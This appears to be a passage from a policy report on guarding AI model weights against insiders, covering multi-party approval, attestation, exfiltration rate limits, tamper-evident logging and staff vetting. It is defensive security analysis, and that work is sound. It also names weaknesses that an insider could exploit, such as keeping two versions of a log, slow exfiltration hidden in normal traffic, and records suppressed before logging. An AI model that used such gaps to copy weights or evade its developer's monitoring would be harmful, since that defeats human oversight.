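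Anthropic reports that for repositories connected with model weights and security infrastructure, it requires extra reviews on some changes, cryptographic signatures on all changes, and a designated team to own the critical parts. It also uses Claude to help review routine changes, especially in less sensitive files. Claude may well catch mistakes that a tired engineer would miss. But a model that the company trained and runs is not an independent second approver, so a developer should not include it when counting approvals.

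Custody tends to fail during internal use. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), a leader of the task force behind the SL5 draft standard, said that weights sometimes still sat on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected companies to move them back into data centres. Key shares and approval systems in the data centre cannot control a copy on a laptop.

The remedy is to give researchers tools that use the weights without exposing them. Anthropic planned in 2024 to provide such tools. A researcher requests an experiment, and a service that holds the weights runs it and returns the result. The custodian and another body can jointly decide which tools the service accepts, but they can't easily judge each experiment. A permitted tool can also do harm without anyone copying a file, as in Kastner's scenario. Fine-tuning tools are the most troublesome because they normally produce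 a changed model.

### Releasing the key only to approved software

Confidential computing extends joint control to weights in use, at least partly. The idea is to release the decryption key to a particular program instead of to a person. It usually works like this:

1. A processor sets aside a protected area of memory that the machine's operator and its other software can't read.
2. The chip computes a fingerprint of the program in that area and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. This signed statement is called an attestation.
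3. A key service, which another body can run on its own machines, checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved programs.
4. If they match, the service encrypts the key so that only this protected area can open it, and sends it over.
5. The program decrypts the weights inside the protected area and starts work.

For large models, the protection has to cover the accelerators and the links between them as well as the main processor. Nvidia has offered a form of it on its data-centre accelerators since the H100 generation. OpenAI has also asked for it. The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for "advanced AI"* puts trusted computing for AI accelerators first among the measures OpenAI proposed, and reports that the company was working to implement them itself.

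This helps a divided system because control of the weights now depends on control of the list of approved programs. If the custodian and an outside body must both sign each addition, the custodian can't quietly replace the serving program with one that writes the weights to a disk. If the custodian alone maintains the list, the arrangement protects the weights from the data centre's operator but not from the custodian.

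Attestation establishes which program is running, but not whether it is sound. An approved program still gets the key if it has a flaw or an export function that the reviewers overlooked. Clark and Wilson's requirement that whoever certifies a procedure must not be the person who runs it therefore applies here too. The manufacturer also becomes a party to the arrangement, since everyone relies on the signing key it put in the chip. Researchers have repeatedly defeated these protections on some processors, particularly with physical access to the machine, so it still matters who has custody of the building.

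Withdrawing approval is slower than giving it, because the key service can refuse the next request, but a machine that already has the key keeps running until somebody stops it. Research code is also a poor fit for this arrangement, since it may change many times a day and two bodies would have to approve each version. A stable program that serves a finished model to the public is a much better fit.

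### Public service

When a model is offered commercially, its weights are held in memory on many machines, often in several data centres and sometimes in a partner's. Two people cannot approve every customer query. The parties can instead share control over which version is deployed and which software serves it, and they can limit the rate of outbound data.

That limit works because weights are large and answers are small. If, for illustration, the machines holding the two-terabyte model could send out ten megabytes a second in total, copying the whole model would take about 56 hours, even if no customer used the service meanwhile. The same rate would be enough to send more than a million words of ordinary text every second. A thief could shorten the theft by compressing the weights or accepting a rougher copy, but would still be sending an unusual amount of data for many hours.

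Anthropic uses such limits, which it called preliminary in May 2025. It wrote that it expected to reach, over time, rates low enough to make undetected theft very difficult. It also requires partners who host its models to have equivalent controls, including multi-party code review and audit logging. A division of custody has to include those partners, because a copy in a partner's data centre is as useful to a thief as Anthropic's own copy.

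Who can raise the limit matters as much as the limit itself. If the custodian alone can raise it to relieve congestion, he can also raise it during a theft. Requiring the log keeper's agreement for any increase would involve another body and add little extra work, since increases should be rare.

It is unclear whether a company could keep running its models for users at the highest levels of security, which are meant to protect against the most capable states, or would have to close everything. Thiergart listed this as an open research question. Cryptographic methods can compute with split or encrypted numbers so that no machine ever holds them in readable form, but they require so much computation that they have so far been limited to much smaller models.

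### What a stored hash shows

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string called a hash, which is 64 characters long for the common SHA-256 function. Changing one of a trillion numbers in the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to build a different file with the same hash. If the log keeper stores the hash of an approved model, anyone can later recompute it from the custodian's file and see whether the file has changed. Forethought recommends this kind of digital fingerprint.

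Someone other than the custodian must hold the reference copy of the hash, or the custodian could replace both the weights and the hash. The reference must also be updated after each approved round of training, which produces a new hash. The custodian and log keeper should register the new hash along with the parent model's hash and the training job that produced the new model. A model with no registered parent is then easy to spot.

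Hashes cannot detect copying, because copying a file does not change it. The custodian could make illicit copies and the hash would still match. Hashes are also of little help in recognising stolen weights, because a thief can alter a single number to change the file's hash without changing how the model behaves.

A correct weights file on disk also doesn't prove that the accelerators are running it. An approved program can provide much of that proof by hashing the weights as it loads them and starting only if the hash matches, and attestation can confirm that this program was the one in use.

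### What developers and standards ask for now

RAND's 2024 report on model weights set out five security levels, from protection against amateurs up to protection against states that make the developer a priority target. Level 3 covers organised criminals and insiders. *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, which RAND published in August 2026, proposes 262 controls for reaching that level. They are adapted from NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue and address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible. RAND designed the controls for companies to adopt in steps over six to twelve months.

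The framework therefore counts insiders among the ordinary threats at a middle level of security, well below the level a company would need against a determined state. RAND's peer review checked the research behind the framework but did not assess which companies meet that level. In May 2025, Thiergart guessed that most frontier developers were finishing level 2 and approaching level 3, with a few perhaps starting on level 4. She described this as her own estimate, since the companies don't publish their levels, and it is now well over a year old.

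Anthropic drew the line differently when it introduced its ASL-3 protections, which are safeguards for models that might help people make weapons of mass destruction. It committed to strong controls against "basic" insiders, but put "sophisticated" insiders and those compromised by a state out of scope. Despite their names, the basic and sophisticated categories depend on access rather than skill. A basic insider has no access to the systems that process weights, while a sophisticated insider has standing access or can request temporary access. Everyone who can request the weights through the two-party system is therefore a sophisticated insider, whom the standard did not promise to stop.

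Anthropic had widened this exclusion only that month. According to its history of the policy, the text explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" until 14 May 2025.

The ASL-3 standard doesn't cover threats from a developer's own trusted staff, though two-party control does make it harder for a dishonest engineer to steal the weights. The benefit Anthropic stressed was that a compromise of one user account becomes less likely to expose the weights, which is a defence against hackers who have stolen a password. The standard therefore doesn't provide evidence that a frontier developer has guarded its weights against its own trusted staff.

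Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026) leaves the question open. It commits the company to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. The company's own plans in the body of the policy don't repeat the exclusion, and they include logging all critical AI development and using AI to search the logs for worrying behaviour by insiders. The policy also contains the strongest language on the subject from either company. Once AI can automate research in key fields, it recommends controls to prevent even insiders with maximal access, including the chief executive, from getting round the rules on use.

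That is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it can't commit to following such recommendations on its own. It has separate commitments for when it is confident that competitors are doing the same. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, noted the same shift for RAND's security level 4 in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, but stressed that Anthropic was not lowering any existing protection. An industry-wide rule makes sense for a measure that slows a company down against its rivals, but it is harder to see why a company must wait for its competitors before it limits its own chief executive's access to the weights.

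OpenAI gives less detail. Its *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* says that access to storage containing model weights requires approval from several parties, and that permission expires after a set time unless renewed. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, lists encryption, continuous monitoring, multi-party approval and detailed logging for unreleased weights, as well as screening and training for staff and contractors. The framework does not specify how many people must approve, whether they may share a manager, or whether the rule binds executives.

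OpenAI's later announcements have concentrated on the risk from its own models rather than from human insiders. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, the company's changes in August 2026 included tighter infrastructure controls and closer automated monitoring of its models' reasoning and tool use. Those measures would constrain people only incidentally.

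Outsiders have checked some of these controls. Both companies report SOC 2 Type 2 audits, in which an accounting firm tests whether a company's stated controls worked over a period, and ISO 27001 certification, which covers how a company manages information security. Anthropic also says that third parties audited the initial design of its ASL-3 controls and suggested important improvements. These checks have value, but neither company's account includes an auditor's findings on multi-party approval for weights, and general certification can't show whether two employees could defeat it. Anthropic also promises a roughly annual outside review of its compliance with the policy, but the review will cover only whether the company followed its procedures.

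OpenAI wrote its framework to satisfy California's frontier AI law, which forbids materially false statements about compliance, so the company has a legal reason not to exaggerate. But readers still don't have the test results. For now, the public largely has to take the companies' word that two-party control exists, and has no good evidence of how well it works.

### The NSA's two-person rule

The best public evidence about how such rules work in practice comes from the US National Security Agency, which had strong reasons to get them right. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor who had worked as a system administrator for the agency, gave journalists a huge number of its secret files. The agency responded with a programme called Secure the Net, which included two-person access to its data centres and machine rooms.

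Three years later the US Defense Department's inspector general reviewed seven of the programme's measures on privileged access. The report, *The National Security Agency Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016), became public in redacted form after *The New York Times* sued for it. The auditors found that the agency had at least partly carried out four of the seven. It had introduced the two-person rule but had no proper guidance on managing the physical keys and did not consistently secure the equipment inside the rooms. It had also introduced a second authentication step for system administrators, but not for all high-risk users.

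The agency had done worse on the other three measures. It had not effectively reduced the number of people with privileged access or the number authorised to transfer data, and it had not fully installed the technology to oversee what privileged users did. Officials couldn't show how many privileged users they had started with, because they no longer had the manually kept spreadsheet in which they had counted them.

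An AI developer may find two-party control easier to implement than the NSA did, because it is younger, its systems are more uniform, and it can write many of its access rules in software from the start. But the NSA had classified networks, armed guards, a public humiliation to learn from, and an inspector general who could inspect it in person. The inspector general belongs to the same department as the NSA but doesn't work for the agency's director, and only that outside inspection uncovered the unsecured equipment behind a door that was supposed to require two people. A developer that announces two-party control should expect similar gaps, and should start by counting the people who can reach its weights and storing the list securely.

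## Keeping audit logs outside the custodian's reach

NSA officials lost their count of privileged users through carelessness, but an insider may destroy records on purpose. This is easiest when the same people control an asset and run its logs.

### The Ubiquiti case

In December 2020 Nickolas Sharp, a senior developer at a New York technology company, used his administrator access to download gigabytes of his employer's confidential data, according to *Former Employee Of Technology Company Sentenced To Six Years In Prison* (2023), a press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York. He changed how long the company kept its logs and renamed session files to make coworkers look responsible. The next month, while working on the team repairing the damage, he posed as an outside hacker and sent the company a ransom note asking for 50 bitcoin, then worth about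 $1.9 million. When the company refused, he published some of the files.

Prosecutors call the company only "Company-1", but SecurityWeek identifies it as Ubiquiti, a wireless equipment maker. The Record's *Feds get guilty plea in Ubiquiti data extortion case* adds that Sharp's job included securing the company's cloud infrastructure. One person could therefore take the data, tamper with the evidence and help the company respond to the theft.

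Some of the evidence against him lay outside his employer's systems. The prosecutors' earlier announcement, *Former Employee Of Technology Company Charged With Stealing Confidential Data* (2021), alleged that he hid his internet address behind Surfshark, a commercial service, until a brief outage at his home exposed it. When FBI agents searched the house in March 2021, he denied having used Surfshark before the company discovered the theft. The agents had records showing he had bought it the previous July, and he told them someone else must have used his PayPal account. He later pleaded guilty and received six years in prison.

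The thief's home internet failed at the right moment only by luck. An AI developer can avoid depending on such luck by keeping its logs where a thief can't change them.

### Which parts of logging need an independent keeper?

Logging consists of five jobs: deciding what to record, producing the record, storing it, reading it and deleting it. Companies often give all five to one team. The table shows one illustrative way to divide them, not a published scheme.

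| Job | Who does it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what to record | The custodian proposes, and the log keeper must agree before anything is dropped | The custodian knows its systems best, but could leave out awkward events |
| Producing the record | The custodian's machines, which send each record at once | The machine that copies the weights has the details of the copy |
| Storing | The log keeper | The custodian could otherwise alter its own history |
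| Reading | Investigators, with another body's approval | The log keeper can preserve a record without reading it |
| Deleting | The log keeper and another body together | Either could otherwise erase evidence alone |

An independent log keeper therefore needs full control of storage, plus a veto over deletion and over any cut in what the systems record. The veto over deletion should also cover changes to the retention period, because a log keeper that stores every record but lets the custodian decide how long to keep them has the weakness that Sharp exploited.

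Producing log records is harder to protect because it has to happen on the custodian's machines. Until a record reaches the log keeper, the custodian's administrators may be able to change or drop it. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025) addresses this gap for a hacker who breaks into a machine and then takes it over. Its logging system replaces its secret signing key after every record. By the time the hacker has full control, the keys that signed the records of the break-in no longer exist, so he can't forge those records. This does little against the custodian's own administrator, who has full control before a theft begins.

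A developer can narrow the gap by allowing an action only after it has been recorded. For example, the service that releases the decryption key could wait for a signed receipt from the log keeper, so a custodian who suppressed the record would get no key. NIST describes a blunter control that shuts down all or part of a system when its audit logging fails, unless another logging method is available.

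### NIST's AU-9

AU-9, a control in NIST's catalogue, requires an organisation to protect audit records and logging tools from unauthorised access, change and deletion, and to alert chosen people when it detects any of these. Seven enhancements add further requirements. NIST also publishes baselines, which are sets of controls for systems whose failure would have a low, moderate or high impact. Open Security Architecture's *AU-09 Protection of Audit Information* lists the enhancements in each baseline.

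| Enhancement | Requirement | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| AU-9(1) | Write audit trails to hardware that allows no rewriting | None |
| AU-9(2) | Store records on a physically different system from the one under audit | High |
| AU-9(3) | Protect the integrity of records and logging tools with cryptography | High |
| AU-9(4) | Let only a chosen subset of privileged users manage logging | Moderate, high |
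| AU-9(5) | Require two people to approve moving or deleting records | None |
| AU-9(6) | Limit chosen privileged users to read-only access | None |
| AU-9(7) | Store records on a machine with a different operating system | None |

AU-9(4) comes closest to Sharp's case. In it, NIST warns that privileged users who are being audited may obstruct the audit or change its records. AU-9(5) would have required Sharp to get a second person's approval, but only if the company treated shortening the retention period as a deletion.

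An organisation can adopt enhancements outside its baseline, and the U.S. Department of Education's *Information Technology (IT) Audit and Accountability (AU) Standard* (2025) includes both dual authorization and read-only access. But AU-9, like AC-5, doesn't require a separate body, even with all seven enhancements.

### Hash chains

The separate body that holds the logs could itself be dishonest. If it alters a record, cryptography can expose the change to anyone who kept a short hash of the earlier log, though it can't prevent the change.

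The simplest method is a hash chain. The log keeper hashes the first record, joins the result to the second record, hashes the two together, and carries on in the same way:

C₁ = H(X₁), and Cᵢ = H(Cᵢ₋₁ ‖ Xᵢ) for each later record.

Here Xᵢ is the i-th record, H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two strings end to end. The latest value, called the head, depends on every record so far. If someone edits record 3 in a chain of ten, every value from C₃ to C₁₀ changes.

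However, a log keeper who controls the whole chain can edit record 3 and recompute everything after it, leaving no visible flaw. He can also cut off the end, because the first eight links of a ten-link chain are themselves a valid chain. *BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on biosecurity screening for AI agents, acknowledges both weaknesses in its own software, where one administrator controls both the log and the program that verifies it. The remedy is for a second party to hold the latest head and the number of records. With SHA-256 the head is only 32 bytes, so this takes almost no storage.

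Checking a chain takes a lot of data, though, because the log keeper can prove that an old record is still there only by accounting for every later record too. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, calculated that in a log of 80 million events, a proof for a randomly chosen event would need 40 million hashes on average, or about 800 megabytes.

### Merkle trees

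A Merkle tree makes the proofs small. Take a log of eight records. The log keeper hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs to get four values, then two, then a single value called the root. Suppose the vetting authority holds a copy of the root and wants to check that record 3 is in the log. The log keeper sends record 3 and three hashes, and the authority does the following:

1. It hashes record 3 and combines the result with the hash of record 4, which gives the value for records 3 and 4.
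2. It combines that with the value for records 1 and 2, which gives the value for records 1 to 4.
3. It combines that with the value for records 5 to 8, which gives the root.

If the answer matches the root it already holds, record 3 is in the log, unaltered. The three hashes are an inclusion proof. Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof. The proof for a log of 1,048,576 (2^20) records needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

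A consistency proof shows that a longer log still contains everything in a shorter one. Suppose an auditor saved the root hash when the log had four records, and it now has eight. The old root is also the hash for records 1 to 4 in the new tree, so the log keeper sends only the hash for records 5 to 8. The auditor combines the two hashes and checks that the result matches the new root. If anyone had changed record 2 in the meantime, it would not match. The proof is a little longer when the old records don't exactly fill one side of the tree. For example, growing from six records to eight takes three hashes.

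Crosby and Wallach designed a tree of this kind for a logger that might be dishonest from the start. Their proofs contain more than the path from a record to the root, but still needed only about 3 kilobytes for the log of 80 million events. The prototype handled 1,750 events a second, or about 150 million a day, on one core of a 2009 processor. That is fast enough to log every access to the weights.

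Somebody has to ask for the proofs, since a logger who knows that nobody will check a record can safely change it. Crosby and Wallach suggest that auditors can check a random sample, because a logger who tampers regularly will soon be caught. Sampling works less well for weights, because a thief may need to hide only one copy. If an auditor samples 5% of records, a logger who alters 50 of them escapes detection about 8% of the time, but one who alters a single record escapes 95% of the time. The auditor should therefore check every record of a copy being made, which is practical because approved copies of whole models are rare.

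Each of those records can carry a flag that marks it as important. In Crosby and Wallach's tree, a branch is also flagged if any record beneath it is, and the log keeper includes the flags when it computes the hashes. An auditor can then ask for all the flagged records and receive a proof that the list is complete. The same method lets the log keeper purge old routine records while proving that it kept the important ones. The program that submits a record also sets its flag, so the log keeper must have some control over which records that program flags.

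### Outside witnesses

A dishonest log keeper can also keep two logs. One contains the record of an illicit copy, and he uses it to issue the receipt that the key service requires. He shows the vetting authority the other log, which omits that record. Each log is consistent with its own earlier versions, so each reader's proofs succeed. The readers will discover the fraud only if they compare roots.

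Certificate Transparency, the best-known system of Merkle-tree logs, ran into this problem. It keeps public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. If a dishonest or hacked authority issues a certificate for a bank's website to an impostor, the bank can find it in the logs. According to Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs*, that organisation submits every certificate it issues and runs logs of its own. One Let's Encrypt log closed with 144,660,325 entries, yet an inclusion proof for it needs at most 28 hashes. *NovaFabric* (2026), a paper on records of AI agents' work, recounts that Certificate Transparency's designers recognised the danger of two versions of a log but left the mechanism for comparing them to future work. Kong (2026), in *CTng*, still lists this danger among the system's weaknesses.

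Witnesses, outside parties that each keep the last root they signed, fill this gap. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes how the log keeper sends a witness a new root with a consistency proof, and the witness signs the root only if the proof connects it to the last one it signed. Under the specification *tlog cosignature*, readers' software then rejects any root that lacks enough signatures.

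The number of signatures readers should require depends on how many witnesses might be dishonest. If there are n witnesses and readers require q signatures, a log keeper who presents two versions of the log needs q signatures on each. An honest witness will sign only one version, so the keeper needs at least 2q − n dishonest witnesses to sign both. With 15 witnesses and a bare majority of eight, one dishonest witness is enough. If readers require 11 signatures, the keeper needs seven. But the stricter rule makes the log easier to halt, because readers will reject new roots once five witnesses are offline, instead of eight.

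These numbers hold only if the witnesses are separate parties. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-49834* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, reports a flaw in sigstore-go, a software library for checking signatures. A user could require confirmation from several logs, but the library didn't check that the confirmations came from different operators, so one compromised log could satisfy the whole requirement.

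A witness sees a root and a record count but not the records, so even a rival AI company could serve as one without learning what the developer's staff were doing. For the same reason, a witness can't tell whether a record is true.

Witness networks are still young. transparency.dev reports 15 purpose-built devices held by trusted volunteers around the world, all under a single operator, Google's TrustFabric team. The team also runs witnesses for testing and staging, but says its production witness is still in preparation. IPng, an independent operator, reports being at the same stage on its *Certificate Transparency* page. A developer that wanted witnesses now would probably have to recruit its own.

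The internet company Cloudflare already audits WhatsApp's directory of its users' encryption keys, as Galicer, Meunier and Lewi describe in *Auditing Key Transparency*. Its checks include whether each version of the directory is unique and follows the last in order. This shows that one company can check another's records continuously, but WhatsApp volunteered for the audits, and an AI developer's chief executive might not agree to them.

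### Records that were never made

Witnesses and Merkle trees protect only the records that reach the log. If the custodian's machine copies a model without sending a record, every proof will still succeed, but the log won't show the copy. Requiring a receipt before releasing the key doesn't prevent unlogged copying once a machine has decrypted the weights.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, treats integrity and completeness as separate properties. In one example, a firm says that a person approves every email its AI agent sends outside the company. The agent's own log can't establish this, even if it is signed, because the agent could send an email without logging it. The auditor needs a record that the agent doesn't write, made at a point every outgoing email must pass through, such as the mail gateway. Zhao proves, within a stated model, that no evidence can support such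 a claim without an independent record of this kind.

The paper also distinguishes between contradicted, undecidable and supported claims, and these verdicts apply easily to model weights. Suppose a developer claims that two people approved every copy of a model in March. One authenticated copy with no approval contradicts the claim, provided the approval records are complete. If a week of those records is missing, the claim may be undecidable. To support the claim, the auditor needs evidence that the log includes every copy, and must then find approvals from two people for each one.

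The two records have to be checked against each other in both directions. *Hearsay* (2026) applies this to the software that runs an AI agent and writes the record of its work. A separate program logs every request to the model and every reply. Anything found only in the separate log was omitted from the agent's record, and anything found only in the agent's record was invented or rewritten. Giving readers the separate log did not improve their answers, so the paper compares the two by fixed rules instead of relying on judgement.

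For weights, the useful second records are those of things a thief can hardly avoid. The numbers below are illustrations.

*Network volume.* If approved transfers out of an enclave total 6 terabytes in a month but a counter on the outgoing link shows 8.1, somebody has to explain the extra 2.1 terabytes, which is about the size of a trillion-parameter model. The counter is better at detecting fast theft than slow theft. A thief who sent a tenth of a megabyte a second would need about 231 days to take two terabytes, but so small a flow could go unnoticed in the ordinary variation of traffic.

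Compute accounting can reveal misuse that moves no files, such as the secret training run in Kastner's scenario. A cluster of 10,000 accelerators provides 7.2 million accelerator-hours in a 30-day month. If logged jobs and idle time account for 6.9 million, the missing 300,000 could run 1,000 accelerators for 12.5 days. But the accounts show only how long the machines ran, so they would not expose an unauthorized job logged under a legitimate name. A small fine-tuning run might also be indistinguishable from rounding error.

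NIST suggests comparing system logs with records of who was in the building. A session at a terminal inside the enclave, under the name of an engineer who never entered, points to a stolen login or a forged record. Sharp tried to shift blame onto coworkers by renaming session files, and this comparison could help clear those coworkers if the work required being on site. Visits to the building with no matching work should also be questioned, especially when models are carried between buildings on drives.

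None of these comparisons is independent if the custodian also runs the counters, the accounts and the doors. A company that rents its computing can use the cloud provider's bill, which its own staff don't produce. A company that owns its data centres could have the log keeper install the network counters and read the electricity meters, although electricity use is only a rough guide to what a cluster is doing.

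*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* proposes that developers tell regulators how they monitor access to internal models and whether they log every interaction. Its list of evidence on insiders omits who can change or delete those logs and whether anyone compares them with another record. A regulator would learn more from those two details than from the size of the log.

### The log keeper as a surveillance office

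Good logs also record in detail when staff work, which documents they open and what they ask the company's models, perhaps including complaints they haven't yet made to anyone. NIST's catalogue provides for combining audit records with information such as past policy violations and harassment incidents. According to the catalogue, this generally happens only when someone is under suspicion, and organisations take legal advice first.

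Audit logs meant to restrain a company's leaders can also help them look for a critic, even if nobody touches the weights or alters a record. Suppose a memo criticising the company's safety work leaks, and the chief executive asks the log keeper who opened it. The log keeper truthfully gives him eleven names.

One answer is to store records in a form the log keeper cannot read. Crosby and Wallach leave secrecy to encryption, and their method works just as well on encrypted records. Sigsum, an open-source logging system, goes further and accepts only signed checksums of the data, which stays elsewhere. Its developers suggest using it to log shell access (direct command of a machine) and emergency access, both of which matter to a custodian. But a checksum alone does not hide a short record well. Someone who suspects that the record says "this engineer opened this memo" can hash that sentence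 with each staff member's name until one matches, so the record needs a long random number mixed in before it is hashed.

Encrypting the whole log would also stop the alarms from working. An alarm for copies made with only one approval needs the model, the amount of data and the number of approvals, but not the engineer's name. The custodian's software could leave those fields readable, replace the name with a code and encrypt the rest. Two bodies other than the log keeper could hold shares of the key. They would need backups of their shares, because losing the key would make the encrypted parts of the log permanently unreadable.

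Another reply is to require a second body's approval for each query. An investigator who wants more than the alarms provide would have to name the records, the period and the reason. The approver could allow a search for unapproved copies of a model and refuse a search for everyone who opened the memo. NIST's dual authorization enhancement for logs covers moving and deleting records but not reading them, so a developer would have to add this rule itself. The vetting authority would be a poor approver because it will often be the body requesting the search. Any approver who hears only the investigator's side may also come to approve every request.

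That is a reason to log the queries too. Each query, with its stated reason and the name of its approver, can go into the same witnessed tree as the other records, so the log keeper can't quietly remove it. Someone independent of the log keeper, perhaps an outside auditor or a staff representative, has to read these entries. There should be few enough to read in full, since investigators might make forty queries a month, while an access log may grow by millions of records a day. Anyone who read all forty would find the one about the memo.

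## Dividing the power to vet people

A search of the logs can identify the eleven people who opened a memo, but removing any of them is the vetting authority's job. Vetting involves at least six steps: setting the criteria, investigating a person, deciding whether to trust him, monitoring him afterwards, suspending his access if something looks wrong, and hearing his appeal. Someone who controls all six can write a rule, find an opponent who has broken it, and judge the opponent's appeal. Governments have divided these steps for decades, though less cleanly than one might expect.

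### How two governments divide the steps

The table shows the usual arrangement for an employee of an American defence contractor and for a British official.

| Step | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Setting criteria | Director of National Intelligence | Cabinet Office |
| Investigating | Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency | UK Security Vetting, part of the Cabinet Office |
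| Deciding | The same agency, through different staff | The department that employs the official |
| Monitoring | The same agency, with reports from the employer | The department and UK Security Vetting |
| Suspending | Defense Department | The department |
| Hearing appeals | Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals | The department, then an independent panel that advises its head |

The American agency that investigates most contractors also decides most of their cases. Its investigators and adjudicators are different people, but they have the same director. Some intelligence agencies go further, investigating and clearing their own staff.

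ODNI's *Federal Personnel Vetting Management Standards* (2024) also divide responsibility by subject. The Director of National Intelligence oversees security vetting, while the head of the government's personnel office oversees suitability for employment and credentialing. RAND likewise distinguishes fitness for a government job from eligibility for a security clearance. An AI developer could use the same distinction, so that an engineer who loses access to the weights does not automatically lose their job. A mistaken vetting decision would then do less harm, and the vetting authority would find it easier to act on a real doubt.

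Employers keep a good deal of power in both countries. At the Bureau of Reclamation, an American agency that manages dams, personnel offices make sure that every post has a risk level, start the background checks and carry out the final decisions. The risk level determines how closely the person in the post is checked. A contractor can't clear its own staff, but it chooses whom to hire and put forward. In Britain, the Industry Security Assurance Centre's *Industry Personnel Security Assurance* (2021) sets standards for how contractors screen people before vetting, and how they monitor, investigate and discipline them.

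An outside vetting authority can't fully protect a custodian who refuses an improper order, because even if he keeps his clearance, his manager can transfer him to unrelated work, such as the payroll system. A developer could close this gap by requiring another body's consent before anyone dismisses or reassigns a custodian or log administrator.

### When the decider overrules the investigator

Britain has one body investigate people and another decide whether to clear them, an arrangement that recently failed in public. UK Security Vetting (UKSV) only makes recommendations, which departments almost always follow, according to Elliott's *Peter Mandelson failed security vetting before US role*. In January 2025 UKSV advised against clearing Peter Mandelson, whom the Prime Minister had already announced as ambassador to Washington. The Foreign Office cleared him anyway, reportedly within 48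 hours (LabourList, *Mandelson denied UKSV clearing before decision overruled by Foreign Office*, 2026, drawing on a *Guardian* investigation).

The Prime Minister learned of this in April 2026. Solicitors Journal's *Peter Mandelson’s vetting decision raises concerns* quotes an email in which the Prime Minister's private secretary noted that a colleague "had not seen the audit trail for this decision". The Foreign Office's top official, Olly Robbins, lost his job over the affair and has challenged his dismissal, Civil Service World reported in *Olly Robbins launches legal challenge over Mandelson vetting sacking* (2026).

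Investigators are often wrong, so someone needs the power to overrule them. That power belonged to the Foreign Office, which also needed an ambassador, and the Prime Minister had already named one. The Foreign Office did not have to tell anyone outside the department that it had rejected the investigators' advice. An AI developer could let the decider overrule the investigator, but require the decider to send reasons to the log keeper and to a reviewer who doesn't need the post filled.

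Clearance can also be conditional. A question recorded in UK Parliament's *Lord Mandelson* (2026) lists five possible outcomes, including clearance with aftercare (continued checks) and clearance with restrictions. Somebody then has to enforce the restrictions. In the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Dame Emily Thornberry comments on Mandelson papers* (2026), the committee's chair was still asking which meetings officials had kept Mandelson out of and what information they had withheld from him. Restrictions should be easier to enforce at an AI company, where the custodian's software can let an engineer run a model but not copy it.

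### The SL5 draft's five levels

The draft SL5 standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, contains the fullest published scheme for vetting an AI company's staff. It has the company assign every post one of five sensitivity levels, based on the post's access to protected models and critical infrastructure. Higher levels add obligations to those of the lower levels.

| Level | Vetting | Monitoring | Obligations added |
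|---|---|---|---|
| 1, ordinary corporate access | Disclosure form and baseline checks | Periodic criminal checks and account audits | Confidentiality agreement, acceptance of monitoring |
| 2 | Deeper than level 1 | As level 1 | None beyond level 1 |
| 3 | Deeper again | Closer | Reporting foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| 4 | Verified interviews with the candidate and referees | Closer again | Acceptance of dual authorization, notice of travel |
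| 5, custodians of weights | Verified interviews | Intensive monitoring of their work on compartmented systems | Special rules for custodians, restrictions after leaving |

The disclosure form is modeled on the long questionnaire for US security clearances, but the company may check the answers only against sources open to private firms. People are rescreened every 18 months at level 1, with the interval shortening to 13 months by level 5. They are also rescreened after moving to a more sensitive post or after a warning from monitoring.

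Only people at level 5 may enter the Red Zones without an escort. These are the physically hardened areas that contain any system with a network path to protected information, and two authorised people must be present in them at all times. A level 4 engineer or a visiting repairer needs a level 5 escort throughout, and the company logs everything the visitor does. At least one level 5 custodian must also take part in dual authorisation for operations on the weights.

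According to the draft, its levels are the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearance, but may not be enough. A company can call a candidate's referees, but it can't search intelligence files for the candidate's name. The draft lists classified contracts, information from government and new laws as things developers may need, but leaves open whether government must be involved. Weak vetting is also one of the draft's reasons for requiring dual authorization, so the custodian's controls partly make up for what the vetting authority can't find out.

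The SL5 Task Force's *PS-3 Personnel Screening*, a revised text on an unofficial site, describes two ways to vet people. The first relies on government investigators and adjudicators. It offers the strongest assurance but may need new legal authority. The second uses the five levels without government participation, though it would benefit greatly from government information.

The draft is less specific about who should take each step. It leaves the criteria for deciding cases to a separate document, and calls for an insider threat programme that coordinates information security, personnel security, lawyers, human resources and physical security. The programme can trigger the suspension of someone's access. Pooling these sources should help catch a spy, whose debts, travel and odd downloads might each look harmless alone. It also means that one team holds the records, runs the investigation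 and has a quick way to remove people.

According to NIST guidance reproduced in the draft, some insider crimes often follow "ongoing patterns of disgruntled behavior" and conflicts with colleagues. A custodian who had spent a month arguing against improperly copying the model weights would fit that description.

### What AI developers do, and what the law allows

Developers publish little about how they vet staff. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) relays a *Financial Times* report, based on unnamed people close to OpenAI, that the company had tightened vetting, restricted projects to approved staff, and introduced fingerprint scans for sensitive laboratories. One person recalled that at first "you either had everything or nothing". The article leaves out who decides on access and whether a rejected employee can appeal.

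These practices probably fall well short of the SL5 draft. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page by the Institute for Security and Technology about the project behind the draft, states that current best practice at frontier developers does not reach that level. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) expect that protecting a company's research ideas against the most capable states could require intensive vetting and limits on travel and communication. Some of these measures might need government support and years of preparation.

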